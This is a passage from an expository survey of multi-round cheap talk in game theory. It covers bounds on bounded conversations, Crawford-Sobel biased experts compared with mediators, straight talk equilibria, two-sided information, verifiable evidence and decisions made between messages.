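To show that no deadline achieves the last row, add 4.375 times the sender's expected payoff to the receiver's payoff. Both are martingales, so the total at the start equals the average total at the end. One can check action by action that the total at an endpoint is never more than 29.75. It equals 29.75 only if the receiver takes A at a belief of 0, C at 2/7, E at 5/7 or G at 1. At the start, the sender's expected payoff is 2.5, so the receiver can get at most

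$$29.75 - 4.375\cdot 2.5 = 18.8125,$$

and gets exactly that only if the talk always ends at one of those four endpoints. No two of them share a belief or the sender's payoffs, so the players cannot have a last branching. The receiver's best payoff, when the sender gets 2 as type 1 and 3 as type 2, therefore stays below 18.8125 under every deadline but comes as close to it as we like.

The answer to the first of Krishna's questions is therefore no in this game, so the game must violate his condition. Little is lost in practice, since after five rounds the receiver can gain only another 0.0021. The conversation with no deadline also ends with probability one, so this game is not evidence that players ever need to talk forever.

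Small changes in the endpoints can also greatly change what bounded talk can reach. Harris describes an infinite set of points that cluster near $(1,0)$. No two of them share a coordinate, so the players cannot take any step. If we add one point very close to $(1,0)$, the players can start from $(0,1)$ and reach the set by a chain of steps. The closer the new point is to $(1,0)$, the longer the chain. Hulls for talk without a deadline do not jump like this. Slightly inaccurate payoffs could therefore cause large errors in a computation of bounded talk, although Harris's set, like his five points, does not come from a game.

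### A single round can already be hard

In large games, the best equilibrium is hard to compute even with one round of talk. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that it is NP-hard to find the sender's best one-round equilibrium payoff, or even to approximate it within a certain constant factor. No algorithm can therefore do this for every game in polynomial time unless P = NP. The same holds for the highest total payoff in a one-round equilibrium. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any one-round equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does.

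If the sender can commit, however, a linear program finds the sender's best plan quickly. Babichenko and colleagues trace the difficulty to two features of cheap talk. Each type must send only messages that are best for it, and the sender cannot count on a favourable response to a message it never uses in equilibrium. Linear programming can handle either feature alone but not both. A best equilibrium for the sender never needs more messages than there are types, so the number of messages is not what makes the problem hard.

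They also find easy cases. For any fixed number of types, an algorithm can find the sender's best one-round equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of actions. The problem is also easy when the receiver has two actions, and earlier work had found it easy when the sender has transparent motives. In that last case, more rounds cannot help the sender, so the best one-round equilibrium is also the sender's best for conversations of any length. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm exists for three actions, or for any other fixed number above two.

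Computing the best one-round equilibrium is therefore hard for a different reason than counting the rounds a game needs. The hardness proof uses games with many types and many actions. The game with eight actions has only two types, so its best one-round equilibrium is easy to compute, but its payoffs never stop growing as more rounds are allowed.

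## How many rounds help when an expert advises with a known bias?

The games in the earlier sections have only a few types and actions, and most were designed to illustrate a point about the number of rounds. Economists who apply cheap talk to politics, finance or management usually start from Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model. Its standard version has a continuum of types and uses a single number to measure the conflict of interest.

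The sender's type $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver chooses a number $y$ and loses $(y-\theta)^2$. The sender loses $(y-\theta-b)^2$, where $b>0$ is a bias that both players know. For example, the sender could be a consultant who knows the right budget for a project but wants it to be higher by $b$.

The receiver always has a single best action, which is the average type given its belief. It therefore can't keep the sender indifferent by mixing actions, as the receiver did in several earlier games. The sender's indifference must instead come from lotteries and the choice of cut-offs between types. Before chance draws the type, the sender's expected loss in any equilibrium is the receiver's plus $b^2$, so the two players agree on which equilibrium is best.

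### One message

In a one-round equilibrium, the sender reports which of several intervals contains its type. The types that send the same report must form an interval because if two types prefer one of the receiver's responses to another, so does every type between them.

A type on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two actions, so its ideal action lies halfway between them. If the cut-offs are $\theta_0=0,\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$, the actions are the midpoints of the intervals, and the condition is

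$$\theta_i + b = \frac12\left(\frac{\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i}{2}+\frac{\theta_i+\theta_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i = (\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. High reports have to be vague, because otherwise lower types would make them too.

If there are $N$ intervals and the first has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to $N\ell + 2bN(N-1) = 1$. Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. Two intervals require $b<1/4$, so a single message conveys nothing when the bias is 1/4 or more. Three intervals require $b<1/12$.

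At $b=0.1$ the best one-round equilibrium has two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. An interval of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell^3/12$ to the receiver's expected loss, which is therefore

$$\frac{0.3^3+0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.0308.$$

Without talk the loss is $1/12$, or about 0.0833.

### Only the lowest type matters

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues found the smallest loss that any form of communication can achieve if the receiver remains free to choose its action (*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, 2009). Their bound covers conversations of any fixed length, as well as mediation, in which a trusted third party hears the sender's report in private and recommends an action to the receiver.

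Let $L$ be the receiver's expected loss, $c(\theta)$ the expected loss of type $\theta$, and $\bar y(\theta)$ the action that type $\theta$ expects. The receiver always chooses the average type given what it knows, so the covariance between the type and the action equals $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Communication removes this much of the type's prior variance of $\tfrac1{12}$, so $L = \tfrac1{12} - \mathrm{Var}(y)$.

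The sender's incentives determine how the loss changes from one type to the next. Each type could imitate its neighbours and must not gain by doing so, which implies

$$c'(\theta) = -2\,\big(\bar y(\theta)-\theta-b\big).$$

Integrating this from type 0 upwards and then averaging over all types gives the sender's average loss:

$$c(0) - 2\int_0^1 (1-\theta)\big(\bar y(\theta)-\theta-b\big)\,d\theta.$$

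By the two facts about the receiver, the integral equals $L - b/2$. The sender's average loss is therefore $c(0)-2L+b$. It is also $L+b^2$, as noted above. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$L = \frac{b(1-b)+c(0)}{3}.$$

A loss can't be negative, so $L$ is at least $b(1-b)/3$. It equals this bound exactly when type 0 always gets its ideal action, $b$. We can compare any two equilibria at the same bias just by comparing how well type 0 does in each.

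At $b=0.1$ the bound is 0.0300. In the one-round equilibrium, type 0 wants an action of 0.1 but gets 0.15, so $c(0)=0.0025$. The formula gives $0.0925/3\approx 0.0308$, which agrees with the direct calculation.

One round reaches the bound only if the first interval has length $2b$, which happens when $b = 1/(2N^2)$ for a whole number $N$. These biases are 1/2, where the bound equals the loss without talk, then 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on. At every other bias below 1/2, one round does not reach the bound.

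### How a mediator reaches the bound

Goltsman and colleagues show that a mediator can reach the bound at any bias below 1/2, using a scheme that Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura had proposed for a noisy communication channel. Under their formulas at $b=0.1$, the mediator disregards the sender's report with probability 1/126 and recommends 0.1. Otherwise, the mediator recommends 0.1 if the sender reports a type below 0.04, 0.18 if the report is between 0.04 and 0.32, and 0.66 if it is higher.

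Without this noise, a receiver told to choose 0.1 would infer that the type is below 0.04 and choose 0.02. The noise mixes in just enough higher types to raise the average type behind that recommendation to 0.1. It affects all reports equally, so it doesn't change which report a sender prefers. The boundary types are still indifferent; type 0.04, for example, wants 0.14, which is halfway between 0.1 and 0.18.

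A mediator who only passed on the sender's report, or withheld part of it, would not help in this model, because the sender could do the same alone.

The bound assumes that the receiver can ignore the recommendation. If an arbitrator could bind the receiver, the best rule would let the sender choose any action up to $1-b$. At $b=0.1$, the receiver's expected loss would be about 0.0087. Binding the receiver would reduce the loss far more at this bias than either a mediator or an extra round of talk would.

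### Two rounds in place of the mediator

Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, modified Crawford and Sobel's model to allow more than one stage of communication and found two kinds of equilibrium. In the kind that suits small biases, which economists call monotonic, higher types always expect higher actions.

At $b=0.1$, the sender uses the first round to say whether the type is below or above 0.2, and the players hold a jointly controlled lottery in the same round. After "below", the receiver chooses 0.1. After "above", the lottery ends the talk with probability 4/9, and the receiver chooses 0.6. Otherwise, the sender then says whether the type is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7, respectively.

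Type 0.2 has to be indifferent in the first round. Its ideal action is 0.3. Saying "below" leads to 0.1, a loss of 0.04. Saying "above" leads to 0.6 with probability 4/9 and to its ideal action otherwise, which gives an expected loss of

$$\tfrac49\cdot 0.3^2 = 0.04.$$

The lottery keeps type 0.2 indifferent, just as it did type 2 in the forecasting game. In the second report, type 0.4 wants 0.5 and is indifferent between 0.3 and 0.7.

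Type 0 always gets 0.1, its ideal action, so the receiver's loss is exactly 0.0300. A direct calculation confirms this:

$$\frac{0.2^3 + \tfrac49\cdot 0.8^3 + \tfrac59\,(0.2^3+0.6^3)}{12} = 0.03.$$

The two-round conversation does as well as the best mediator, so at this bias no third round could improve on it. For any bias between 1/18 and 1/8, the conversation has the same form, and the first report divides the types at $2b$. Below 1/18, the first report divides them at a higher multiple of $b$, and the second report also subdivides the lower part. For example, at $b=0.05$ the expert first reports whether the type is above 0.4. If it isn't, the expert then reports whether it is above 0.1.

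This construction matches the mediator for every bias up to and including 1/8. (One sentence in the 2017 draft of *Straight Talk* has the inequality reversed and calls the monotonic equilibrium best for biases of at least 1/8.)

### Why no bounded conversation matches the mediator above 1/8

To match the mediator, a conversation must always lead to action $b$ when the expert's type is 0. Goltsman and colleagues work backwards from the last round to find which other types must also always lead to $b$.

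At any point in the conversation, the types that will end up with the action $b$ must be the lowest still possible, because if some type is willing to give up $b$ for another prospect, every higher type strictly prefers that prospect. The types that end up with $b$ must also average $b$, or the receiver would choose a different action. A lottery doesn't change which types are possible, so the same types end up with $b$ whatever its outcome. Therefore, exactly the types from 0 to $2b$ get $b$.

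A type just below $2b$ has an ideal action just below $3b$. It could pretend to be higher than $2b$ and from then on, among the messages that higher types send, always choose the one that leaves the receiver with the lowest estimate. The final action would then fall between $2b$ and $\tfrac12+b$, the average of all types above $2b$. If $b>1/8$, then $\tfrac12+b$ is less than $5b$, so every action in this range is closer to $3b$ than $b$ is. The type would therefore lie, so the equilibrium fails.

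The mediator avoids this problem by sometimes recommending $b$ after a high report. The receiver can't tell when that has happened, whereas in a conversation it hears everything the sender says.

The proof covers conversations with a deadline. The authors suspect that the result also holds without a deadline, but they could not rule out that an unbounded conversation that ends with probability one matches the mediator.

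### Grouping the two extremes

When the bias is above 1/8, one round either gives type 0 an action below its ideal or conveys nothing. At $b=0.2$, type 0's ideal action is 0.2, but the best one-round equilibrium gives it 0.05, and no communication would give it 0.5. Krishna and Morgan's second construction gives type 0 a gamble between an action below its ideal and one that may be above it.

The sender first says whether the type is in a middle interval from $x$ to $z$ or at one of the extremes. After "middle", the sender reveals nothing more. After "extreme", the informative talk stops with probability $\lambda$, and the receiver knows only that the type is either very low or very high. Otherwise, the sender says which in a second report.

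At $b=1/4$, where one round conveys nothing, $x=0.08$, $z\approx0.968$ and $\lambda\approx0.555$ form an equilibrium of this kind.

| What the receiver learns | Action |
|---|---|
| Type in the middle | 0.524 |
| Type at an extreme, then the talk stops | 0.31 |
| Type below 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Type above 0.968 | 0.984 |

Types at the two ends say "extreme" for opposite reasons. The type at 0.08 wants an action of 0.33 and hopes the talk will stop, because the receiver will then choose 0.31. If the talk continues, this type has to admit that it is low, and the receiver chooses 0.04. The type at 0.968 wants an action above 1, so it hopes the talk will continue and the receiver won't choose 0.31. At this value of $\lambda$, both types are indifferent between the gamble and the middle action. The types between them, which are nearly all the others, prefer the middle action.

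Type 0 wants 0.25 but gets 0.31 or 0.04, so its expected loss is about 0.0216. By the formula, the receiver's loss is about 0.0697, compared with 0.0833 under silence and 0.0625 with the mediator. The second round gains about two thirds of what a mediator could.

The equilibrium has three unknowns, $x$, $z$ and $\lambda$, but only two indifference conditions, so a continuum of such equilibria exists at each bias. The one above is very close to the best of them at $b=1/4$.

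### Where this kind of talk stops working

As the bias grows, the middle interval expands until it covers nearly every type. Chen and colleagues use this limit to explain why the construction fails at $b=1/\sqrt8$, or about 0.354.

When $x$ is close to 0 and $z$ is close to 1, the middle action is close to 1/2. If the sender says "extreme" and the talk stops, the receiver chooses some action $\alpha$. This can be any number from 0 to 1, depending on how large the two small extremes are relative to each other. If the talk continues, the type becomes known almost exactly and the sender loses $b^2$. The types near 0 and near 1 are indifferent when

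$$\left(\tfrac12-b\right)^2 = \lambda(\alpha-b)^2+(1-\lambda)b^2,$$

$$\left(\tfrac12+b\right)^2 = \lambda(1+b-\alpha)^2+(1-\lambda)b^2.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\lambda(1+2b-2\alpha)=2b$. One solution is $\alpha=1/2$ with $\lambda=1$, but then the talk always stops and the receiver chooses 1/2 whatever the sender says. The other solution is

$$\lambda = \frac{4b^2}{1-4b^2},\qquad \alpha = \frac12-\frac1{4b}+2b.$$

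This $\lambda$ is a probability only if $8b^2\le1$, or $b\le 1/\sqrt8$. As the bias approaches that value, $\lambda$ rises to 1 and the useful solution merges with the useless one.

This calculation covers only two rounds and very small extremes. The paper also proves that longer conversations fail above $1/\sqrt8$ if they belong to the class described below and have a deadline. The proof bounds the probability that a low type who says "extreme" eventually separates from the high types who said the same. This probability can't be too large, because separation leads to an action that is too low for the low type, and it can't be too small, because the high types want separation. Above $1/\sqrt8$, no probability satisfies both requirements.

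The results divide the biases into five ranges.

| Bias | One round | Longer talk with a deadline | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/8 | Informative | Two rounds match the mediator | Loss of b(1−b)/3 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | Two intervals | Two rounds improve on one, but nothing matches the mediator | Loss of b(1−b)/3 |
| 1/4 to 1/√8 | Uninformative | Two rounds are informative, but nothing matches the mediator | Loss of b(1−b)/3 |
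| 1/√8 to 1/2 | Uninformative | No informative equilibrium known | Loss of b(1−b)/3 |
| Above 1/2 | Uninformative | Uninformative | No help |

Above 1/2 the conflict is so strong that even an arbitrator who could bind the receiver would do best to ignore the sender.

The next table gives the receiver's expected loss for a few values of the bias. The two-round column uses the better of Krishna and Morgan's two constructions.

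| Bias | No talk | Best one round | Two rounds | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0833 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0300 |
| 0.2 | 0.0833 | 0.0608 | 0.0569 | 0.0533 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0697 | 0.0625 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0792 | 0.0700 |

The second round helps most near $b=1/4$, where one round has just become useless. At $b=0.1$, it removes less than 3% of the loss that remains after one round.

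### A third round, and more

When the bias is above 1/8, the mediator's bound leaves room for improvement, so a third round might help. Chen and colleagues wrote *Straight Talk* largely to settle whether it does. Searching all long conversations looked hopeless, so they searched only those with a simple form.

In each round of straight talk, the sender has two messages, and at least one of them ends the informative talk. The lottery that follows has two outcomes, and one of those also ends it. Therefore only one sequence of messages and lottery outcomes can keep the informative talk going for a given number of rounds. The open-ended equilibrium of the game with seven actions has this form. Forges's job market example does not, because some of its lotteries lead to further talk whatever the outcome.

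For biases above 1/4, every informative straight talk equilibrium begins with a middle interval of types leaving the conversation. In each later round, the lowest remaining types in either the bottom group or the top group leave. For biases below 1/4, the players can also begin with a report that divides all the types in two.

Their three-round example has $b=1/4$. The first cut-offs are 0.078 and 0.97, almost the same as in the two-round equilibrium, and the extra round adds a cut-off at 0.99.

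| Round | Who leaves | Action for them | Chance that the lottery then ends the talk | Action if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Types from 0.078 to 0.97 | 0.524 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Types from 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 3 | Everyone else | 0.039 or 0.995 | | |

In round 2, type 0.99 can leave or wait. If it leaves, the receiver chooses 0.98. If it waits, it can probably pass for one of the highest types and get 0.995, which it prefers. But the lottery may end the talk first, in which case the receiver will think the type is probably low and choose 0.15. That is so much worse for the type than 0.98 that a probability of about 0.006 is enough to make it indifferent between leaving and waiting.

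The lower part of the top group leaves first because types above 0.99 prefer to wait. A higher type cares more about a high average action and is more willing to risk a bad outcome to get it.

### How a cut at the top helps the bottom

The new cut is among the highest types, but the receiver gains from it only if type 0 does better. The authors trace the effect from the highest types down to type 0. With the cut at 0.99, type 0.97 can expect only 0.98 by staying in the conversation, instead of 0.985. The middle message becomes more attractive to it, so the middle interval extends slightly further up and the middle action rises. That makes the middle message less attractive to types near $x$, which want a lower action, so $x$ rises too. When the conversation reveals that the type is low, the action is then slightly higher, and type 0 gains because the earlier action was too low for it.

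The paper calls this explanation incomplete, because the stopping probabilities also have to change. The proof takes a straight talk equilibrium in which all the later cuts are at the top, adds one more cut, adjusts the last of the existing cuts, and shows that type 0 gains overall. The corresponding theorem is broader. It states that for biases from 1/8 to $1/\sqrt8$ and any $t\ge2$, the best straight talk equilibrium with $t+1$ rounds is strictly better than every one with $t$ rounds or fewer. The endpoint 1/8 has to be an exception, because one round already matches the mediator there.

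The proof doesn't cover equilibria with later cuts in the bottom group. Such equilibria exist, but the authors conjecture that the best equilibrium of a given length is never one of them. The strict improvement is therefore proved only for equilibria with cuts at the top, and extending it to all straight talk depends on the conjecture.

It is also unproved that straight talk is the best kind of long talk. The paper conjectures that no two-round equilibrium of any kind beats Krishna and Morgan's second construction when the bias is between 1/8 and $1/\sqrt8$, but leaves open whether straight talk is still best with more rounds. It also gives examples of equilibria that are not straight talk. In one, with $b=0.2$, the sender first reveals whether the type is in one of the ranges 0 to 0.02 and 0.179 to 0.88, or in one of the two remaining ranges. After either message, the talk may stop or continue.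 The receiver's loss is about 0.067, which is worse than the 0.061 it can get in one round.

Rounds of straight talk after the second add very little. Chen and colleagues plot the gain from replacing two rounds with infinitely many over the whole range of biases, and it never exceeds about 0.00003. At $b=1/4$, the second round lowers the receiver's loss by 0.0136, more than four hundred times as much. The receiver's loss at that bias is still about 0.007 higher with two rounds than with a mediator, and more straight talk barely narrows this gap. It is unknown whether some other kind of conversation could narrow it further.

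### The limit of ever longer talk

As rounds are added, the extra cuts divide the top group into smaller and smaller pieces. In the best eleven-round equilibrium at $b=1/4$, the cuts are spread fairly evenly over the top group. The paper describes the limit by replacing the rounds with a clock that runs from 0 to 1.

The sender chooses when to stop the clock, if ever, but a lottery may stop it first. If the sender stops it, the receiver learns which types would have stopped at that moment. If the lottery stops it, the receiver learns only that the sender would have waited longer. In the equilibria considered here, types from $x$ to $z$ stop the clock at the start. A type $\theta$ above $z$ stops it at time $\theta$, so the timing reveals the type exactly. Types below $x$ never stop it.

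The lottery has to make each high type willing to stop at its own time and no later. By waiting a short time $dt$, type $\theta$ could pass for a slightly higher type, which would lower its loss by $2b\,dt$. But if the lottery stopped the clock in that time, the receiver would choose $y$, the average of the types still in the conversation. The sender's loss would then be $(\theta+b-y)^2$ when it could have been $b^2$. The two effects balance when the lottery stops the clock at the rate

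$$m(\theta)=\frac{2b}{(\theta+b-y)^2-b^2}.$$

At $b=1/4$, with cut-offs like those in the three-round example, this rate is about 0.64 when $\theta=0.97$ and then falls. The chance that the lottery stops the clock after the start is below 2%, so the many extra rounds rarely matter.

The same mathematics describes an adviser with a fixed type who advises a client repeatedly. The adviser cares equally about every moment, while the client always takes the action that looks best at the time. Stopping the clock then means revealing information that the client will use from then on.

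The paper proves that each of these continuous-time equilibria is the limit of straight talk equilibria with more and more rounds. Its third conjecture is the converse for the best equilibria, that the best straight talk equilibrium converges to the best equilibrium of the game with the clock as the number of rounds grows. The introduction presents this and the claim about two rounds as established results, but the body of the draft labels both as conjectures.

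In Forges's job market example, a deadline removes the applicant's whole benefit from open-ended talk. For the biased expert, however, a deadline of two rounds preserves nearly all the benefit of straight talk, and each later deadline recovers a little more. The benefit also grows gradually with later deadlines in the game with eight actions.

The model also differs from one-round talk, in which players with closer interests exchange more distinct messages. At $b=0.1$, the two-round conversation above can't be improved, and it leads to only four possible actions. At $b=1/4$, where interests are further apart, the best straight talk uses more and more distinct actions as the deadline gets later.

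In the limit, the conversation may take infinitely many reports. If the type is below $x$ and the lottery doesn't intervene, the players must go through every type in the top group, one at a time, before the receiver can be sure that the type is low. This doesn't settle whether any finite game needs endless talk, because the top group can be divided forever only if there are infinitely many types.

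## What changes when both sides are informed, claims can be checked, or decisions come between messages?

In the games so far, only the sender has private information, nobody can check what the sender says, and all the talk comes before a single decision. The geometry depends on all three assumptions. For example, a report leaves the sender's payoffs fixed because every type can send every message and the sender has nothing to learn from the receiver. Dropping any one assumption can change the number of rounds a game needs and how to prove it.

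### Two informed players

Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, each have a private type. An observer following their conversation has to track Ben's belief $p$ about Ann's type, Ann's belief $q$ about Ben's type, Ann's expected payoffs $a$ (one for each of her types), and Ben's expected payoffs $b$ (one for each of his).

Hart's proof for one informed player adds the two messages of an exchange one at a time. This doesn't work for Ann and Ben, because Ann's message tells Ben something about her type and so changes what each type of Ben can expect from the rest of the conversation. If he heard it before choosing his own message, he might choose differently. The players can't replace Ben's message with a joint lottery either, because it carries information about his type.

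Amitai therefore treats a simultaneous exchange as a single step. Suppose Ann sends message $m$ with overall probability $\mu(m)$, and Ben sends $w$ with overall probability $\lambda(w)$. The new $p$ depends only on $m$ and the new $q$ only on $w$, while the new payoffs $a_{m,w}$ and $b_{m,w}$ can depend on both. They must satisfy

$$\sum_w \lambda(w)\,a_{m,w} = a \ \text{ for every } m, \qquad \sum_m \mu(m)\,b_{m,w} = b \ \text{ for every } w.$$

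Ann and Ben each speak without knowing the other's message, so each has to be indifferent between their own messages only on average over what the other might say.

Amitai calls a martingale that moves in such steps admissible. The theorem has the same form as the one for a single informed player. A pair $(a,b)$ is an equilibrium payoff if and only if some admissible martingale starts at $(a,b,p,q)$ and converges to equilibria of the game without talk. The theorem assumes that the two types are independent. This loses no generality, because any finite game becomes one with independent types if we treat all of the other player's types as equally likely and rescale the payoffs to compensate.

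Two of the earlier tools become weaker. A function that rules out a payoff must now be convex along every admissible exchange, and which exchanges are admissible depends on how many messages the players have. Carathéodory's theorem no longer limits the number of messages. Amitai gives an infinite set of points that average to a particular point in one admissible exchange, although no finite subset does.

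### When more rounds cannot make up for a small vocabulary

With one informed player and unlimited rounds, two messages per round are enough. Amitai's main example shows that two are not always enough when both sides are informed.

Ann and Ben each privately draw red, green or blue, independently and with equal probabilities. After talking, each guesses the other's colour. If both are right, each gets 1. If they have the same colour and only one guesses it correctly, that player gets 3 and the other loses 3. Otherwise, both get 0.

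The two payoffs add up to 2 if both players are right and to 0 otherwise. So every type of each player can expect a payoff of 1 only if each player always learns the other's colour.

With three messages, they can announce their colours at the same time. If Ann lies, Ben names the wrong colour. She gets 3 if their colours match, which has probability 1/3, and 0 if they differ. Lying gives her 1 on average, the same as honesty, so announcing the truth is an equilibrium.

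Suppose Ann and Ben each have only two possible messages per round and try to spell out their colours over two rounds. In the first round, each says "red" or "not red". If both say "not red" and Ann is green, she assigns probability 1/2 to Ben being green. She can then raise her expected payoff from 1 to $3\cdot\tfrac12 = 1.5$ by claiming to be blue in the next round.

Every other two-message plan fails too. Suppose Ben reveals something in the first exchange where anyone does. One of his messages makes some colour, say red, more likely than 1/3, and his other message does the same for a different colour, say green. If he sends the first message and Ann is red, she will gain by lying from then on, unless her own message in that exchange has already shown whether she is red. If he sends the second, the same applies to green. Ann doesn't know which message he will send, so hers must show both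 whether she is red and whether she is green. It would then reveal her colour completely, but two messages cannot distinguish three colours.

The plan takes one round with a vocabulary of three messages, but no number of rounds is enough with only two. Amitai extends the game to $n$ colours, with a prize of $n$ in place of 3, so for every $n$ some equilibrium payoffs require a vocabulary of at least $n$ messages. A lower bound on rounds must therefore specify the vocabulary when both sides are informed.

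When each player knows its own payoffs, the other's type matters only through the other's behaviour. This simplifies talk in infinitely repeated games, but not cheap talk before a single decision. For the repeated games, Amitai cites results by Jonathan Shalev and Gadi Koren that players can achieve every equilibrium payoff by revealing everything in the first period. For cheap talk before a single decision, Amitai shows how to convert any finite game into one where players know their own payoffs, without changing its equilibrium payoffs. The conversion gives each player a separate copy of its actions for each of its types, and a large penalty for using the wrong copy.

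### Evidence that is better shown late

*Long Persuasion Games*, by Forges and Koessler, returns to the case where only the sender is informed, but lets the sender prove claims about its type. The sender can always stay silent, and it can prove any true statement of the form "my type is one of these", but no false one.

Their leading example has two equally likely types and five actions. The sender's payoff comes first.

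| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| Type 2 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

As the probability the receiver assigns to type 1 rises from 0 to 1, the receiver's best action moves from A to E, changing at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5. Without evidence, the receiver takes C in every equilibrium, however long the players talk and even if a mediator helps them, so both types of sender get 0.

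Evidence helps even in a single round. If both types always prove who they are, type 1 gets 2 and type 2 gets 1. They can do slightly better by proving less. Suppose type 1 proves its type a third of the time and otherwise stays silent, while type 2 always stays silent. After silence, the receiver's belief is 2/5, which makes it indifferent between B and C. If the receiver then chooses B with probability 2/3, both types get 2 from silence, and type 1 also gets 2 from proving its type. No one-round equilibrium gives either type more than 2.

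In a two-round conversation, both types can get 3. The sender begins with a statement that proves nothing. Type 1 says "probably 1" with probability 3/4, type 2 says it with probability 1/4, and otherwise the sender says "probably 2". The players toss a joint coin in the same exchange.

After "probably 2", the receiver puts probability 1/4 on type 1 and takes B, worth 3 to both types. After "probably 1", that probability is 3/4. If the coins match, the receiver takes D, worth 4 to type 1 and 5 to type 2. If they differ, the sender proves its type in the second round, and the receiver takes E for type 1, worth 2, or A for type 2, worth 1. "Probably 1" therefore gives type 1 an expected $(4+2)/2 = 3$ and type 2 an expected $(5+1)/2 = 3$, the same as "probably 2", so both types are willing to randomise.

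| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, talk of any length | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| One round, both types prove everything | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| One round, type 1 sometimes gives proof | 2 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Two rounds, proof delayed | 3 | 3 | 8.31 |

As in the forecasting game, the sender must wait for the coin tosses before giving the second report. That report cannot be cheap talk, because type 1 would claim to be type 2 and get 5, and type 2 would claim to be type 1 and get 6.

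Delay helps every type of sender, but the receiver would rather have full proof at once. Forges and Koessler find that the set of payoffs stops growing after the players have had two chances to reveal information, with a lottery before each, so more rounds would not help anyone further.

### What evidence does to the geometry

Forges and Koessler still use dimartingales, but with different endpoints. In the two-round equilibrium, just after the coins differ, the sender's payoff is 2 for type 1 and 1 for type 2. If type 1 then proves its type, the receiver takes E, which would give type 2 a payoff of 6, but the dimartingale still lists 1 for type 2. Cheap talk does not allow this, because type 2 could send the same message as type 1 and get 6. With evidence, type 2 can't produce type 1's proof, so the dimartingale can list any payoff for a type that the evidence excludes.

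Evidence also adds a condition. The sender may refuse to prove anything, so the receiver needs a response to silence that deters every type it still considers possible. At each point in the conversation, some action $y$, possibly randomised, must satisfy

$$U^k(y) \le u^k \quad\text{for every type } k \text{ still possible}.$$

In the example, action C does this, since it gives both types 0.

The condition can fail even in a game with two actions. Suppose action A is worth 3 to both types, while B is worth 4 to type 1 and 1 to type 2. The receiver wants A for type 1 and B for type 2, so if both types proved who they were, they would get 3 and 1. Type 1 will prove itself only if the receiver always answers silence with A. But then type 2 stays silent and gets 3 instead of 1. Forges and Koessler show that neither talk nor evidence makes any difference in this game.

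The condition becomes stricter as more types remain possible, so an average of two points that satisfy it may violate it, even if both have the same $u$. The players can reach only points that satisfy the condition at every stage, and the set of such points need not be di-convex.

The response to silence should also be believable. In the two-round equilibrium it is, because a receiver who expected proof and got none can reasonably hold a belief of 1/2, where C is its best action. But the equilibrium in which the sender always stays silent and the receiver always takes C requires the receiver to take C even after the sender has proved its type, when another action would clearly be better. In their revised version, Forges and Koessler exclude such equilibria by requiring perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the receiver's every response must be optimal given some belief consistent with the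 evidence. The set of remaining payoffs neither contains the corresponding set of cheap talk payoffs nor lies within it, so the ability to prove things can eliminate outcomes as well as create them.

Extra rounds can make up for limited evidence. In a single round, the sender may need a separate proof for each set of types. With several rounds, the sender can present proofs one after another, so it is enough that each type can prove, for every other type, that it is not that type. Being able to prove its exact type may not be enough. In one example, a sender of type 2 gets the action it wants by proving "I am type 2 or 3", whereas proving "I am type 2" would lead the receiver to take the other action.

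### Decisions between the messages

In *Dynamic Strategic Information Transmission* (2013), Golosov, Skreta and colleagues study Crawford and Sobel's biased expert, whose type is a number from 0 to 1, but let the receiver act after every message. The type never changes, and only the expert speaks. They prove that the receiver can learn the type exactly within finitely many periods.

Talk before a single decision cannot do this, even with a mediator's help.

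Their simplest example has two periods and an expert who cares only about the first. In the first period the expert reveals only that the type belongs to a certain group. Some groups have four members,

$$\tfrac18-\varepsilon,\quad \tfrac38+\varepsilon,\quad \tfrac12+\varepsilon,\quad 1-\varepsilon,$$

with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/8. The others are pairs, $\tfrac18+\varepsilon$ and $\tfrac78-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/4. Together the groups cover all the types, and the members of each group average 1/2. The receiver therefore chooses 1/2 whichever group the expert names, so a short-sighted expert has no reason to name the wrong one.

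In the second period the expert states the exact type. The expert would want to claim a higher type only if it were less than $2b$ above the true one. Types in the same group are at least 1/8 apart, so the expert tells the truth whenever $b<1/16$.

Full revelation can leave the receiver worse off. In the fully revealing equilibrium, the first action is 1/2 whatever the type, so the receiver loses 0.083 on average on that decision. At $b=0.05$, the best one-round report at the start, followed by silence, would give an average loss of about 0.016 on each of the two decisions. The receiver therefore does better under full revelation only if the second decision has more than about four times the weight of the first.

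A patient expert is harder to keep honest. At $b=0.05$, type 0.375 could name the group that contains 0.425 and then claim to be 0.425. It would get its ideal second action without losing anything in the first period. Golosov and colleagues prevent this by choosing early actions that lower the expert's payoff at the start if it poses as a nearby type. These actions aren't the best ones for the receiver, so the expert induces the receiver to take them by eventually revealing the truth if it complies and babbling from then on if it refuses.

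With several decisions, the receiver will take an action it knows to be wrong in return for later information. When there is only one decision, it has no such incentive and takes only actions it finds optimal at the time. A fully patient expert has the same incentives as with a mediator and one decision, because it values a sequence of actions just as it would value a random draw from them.

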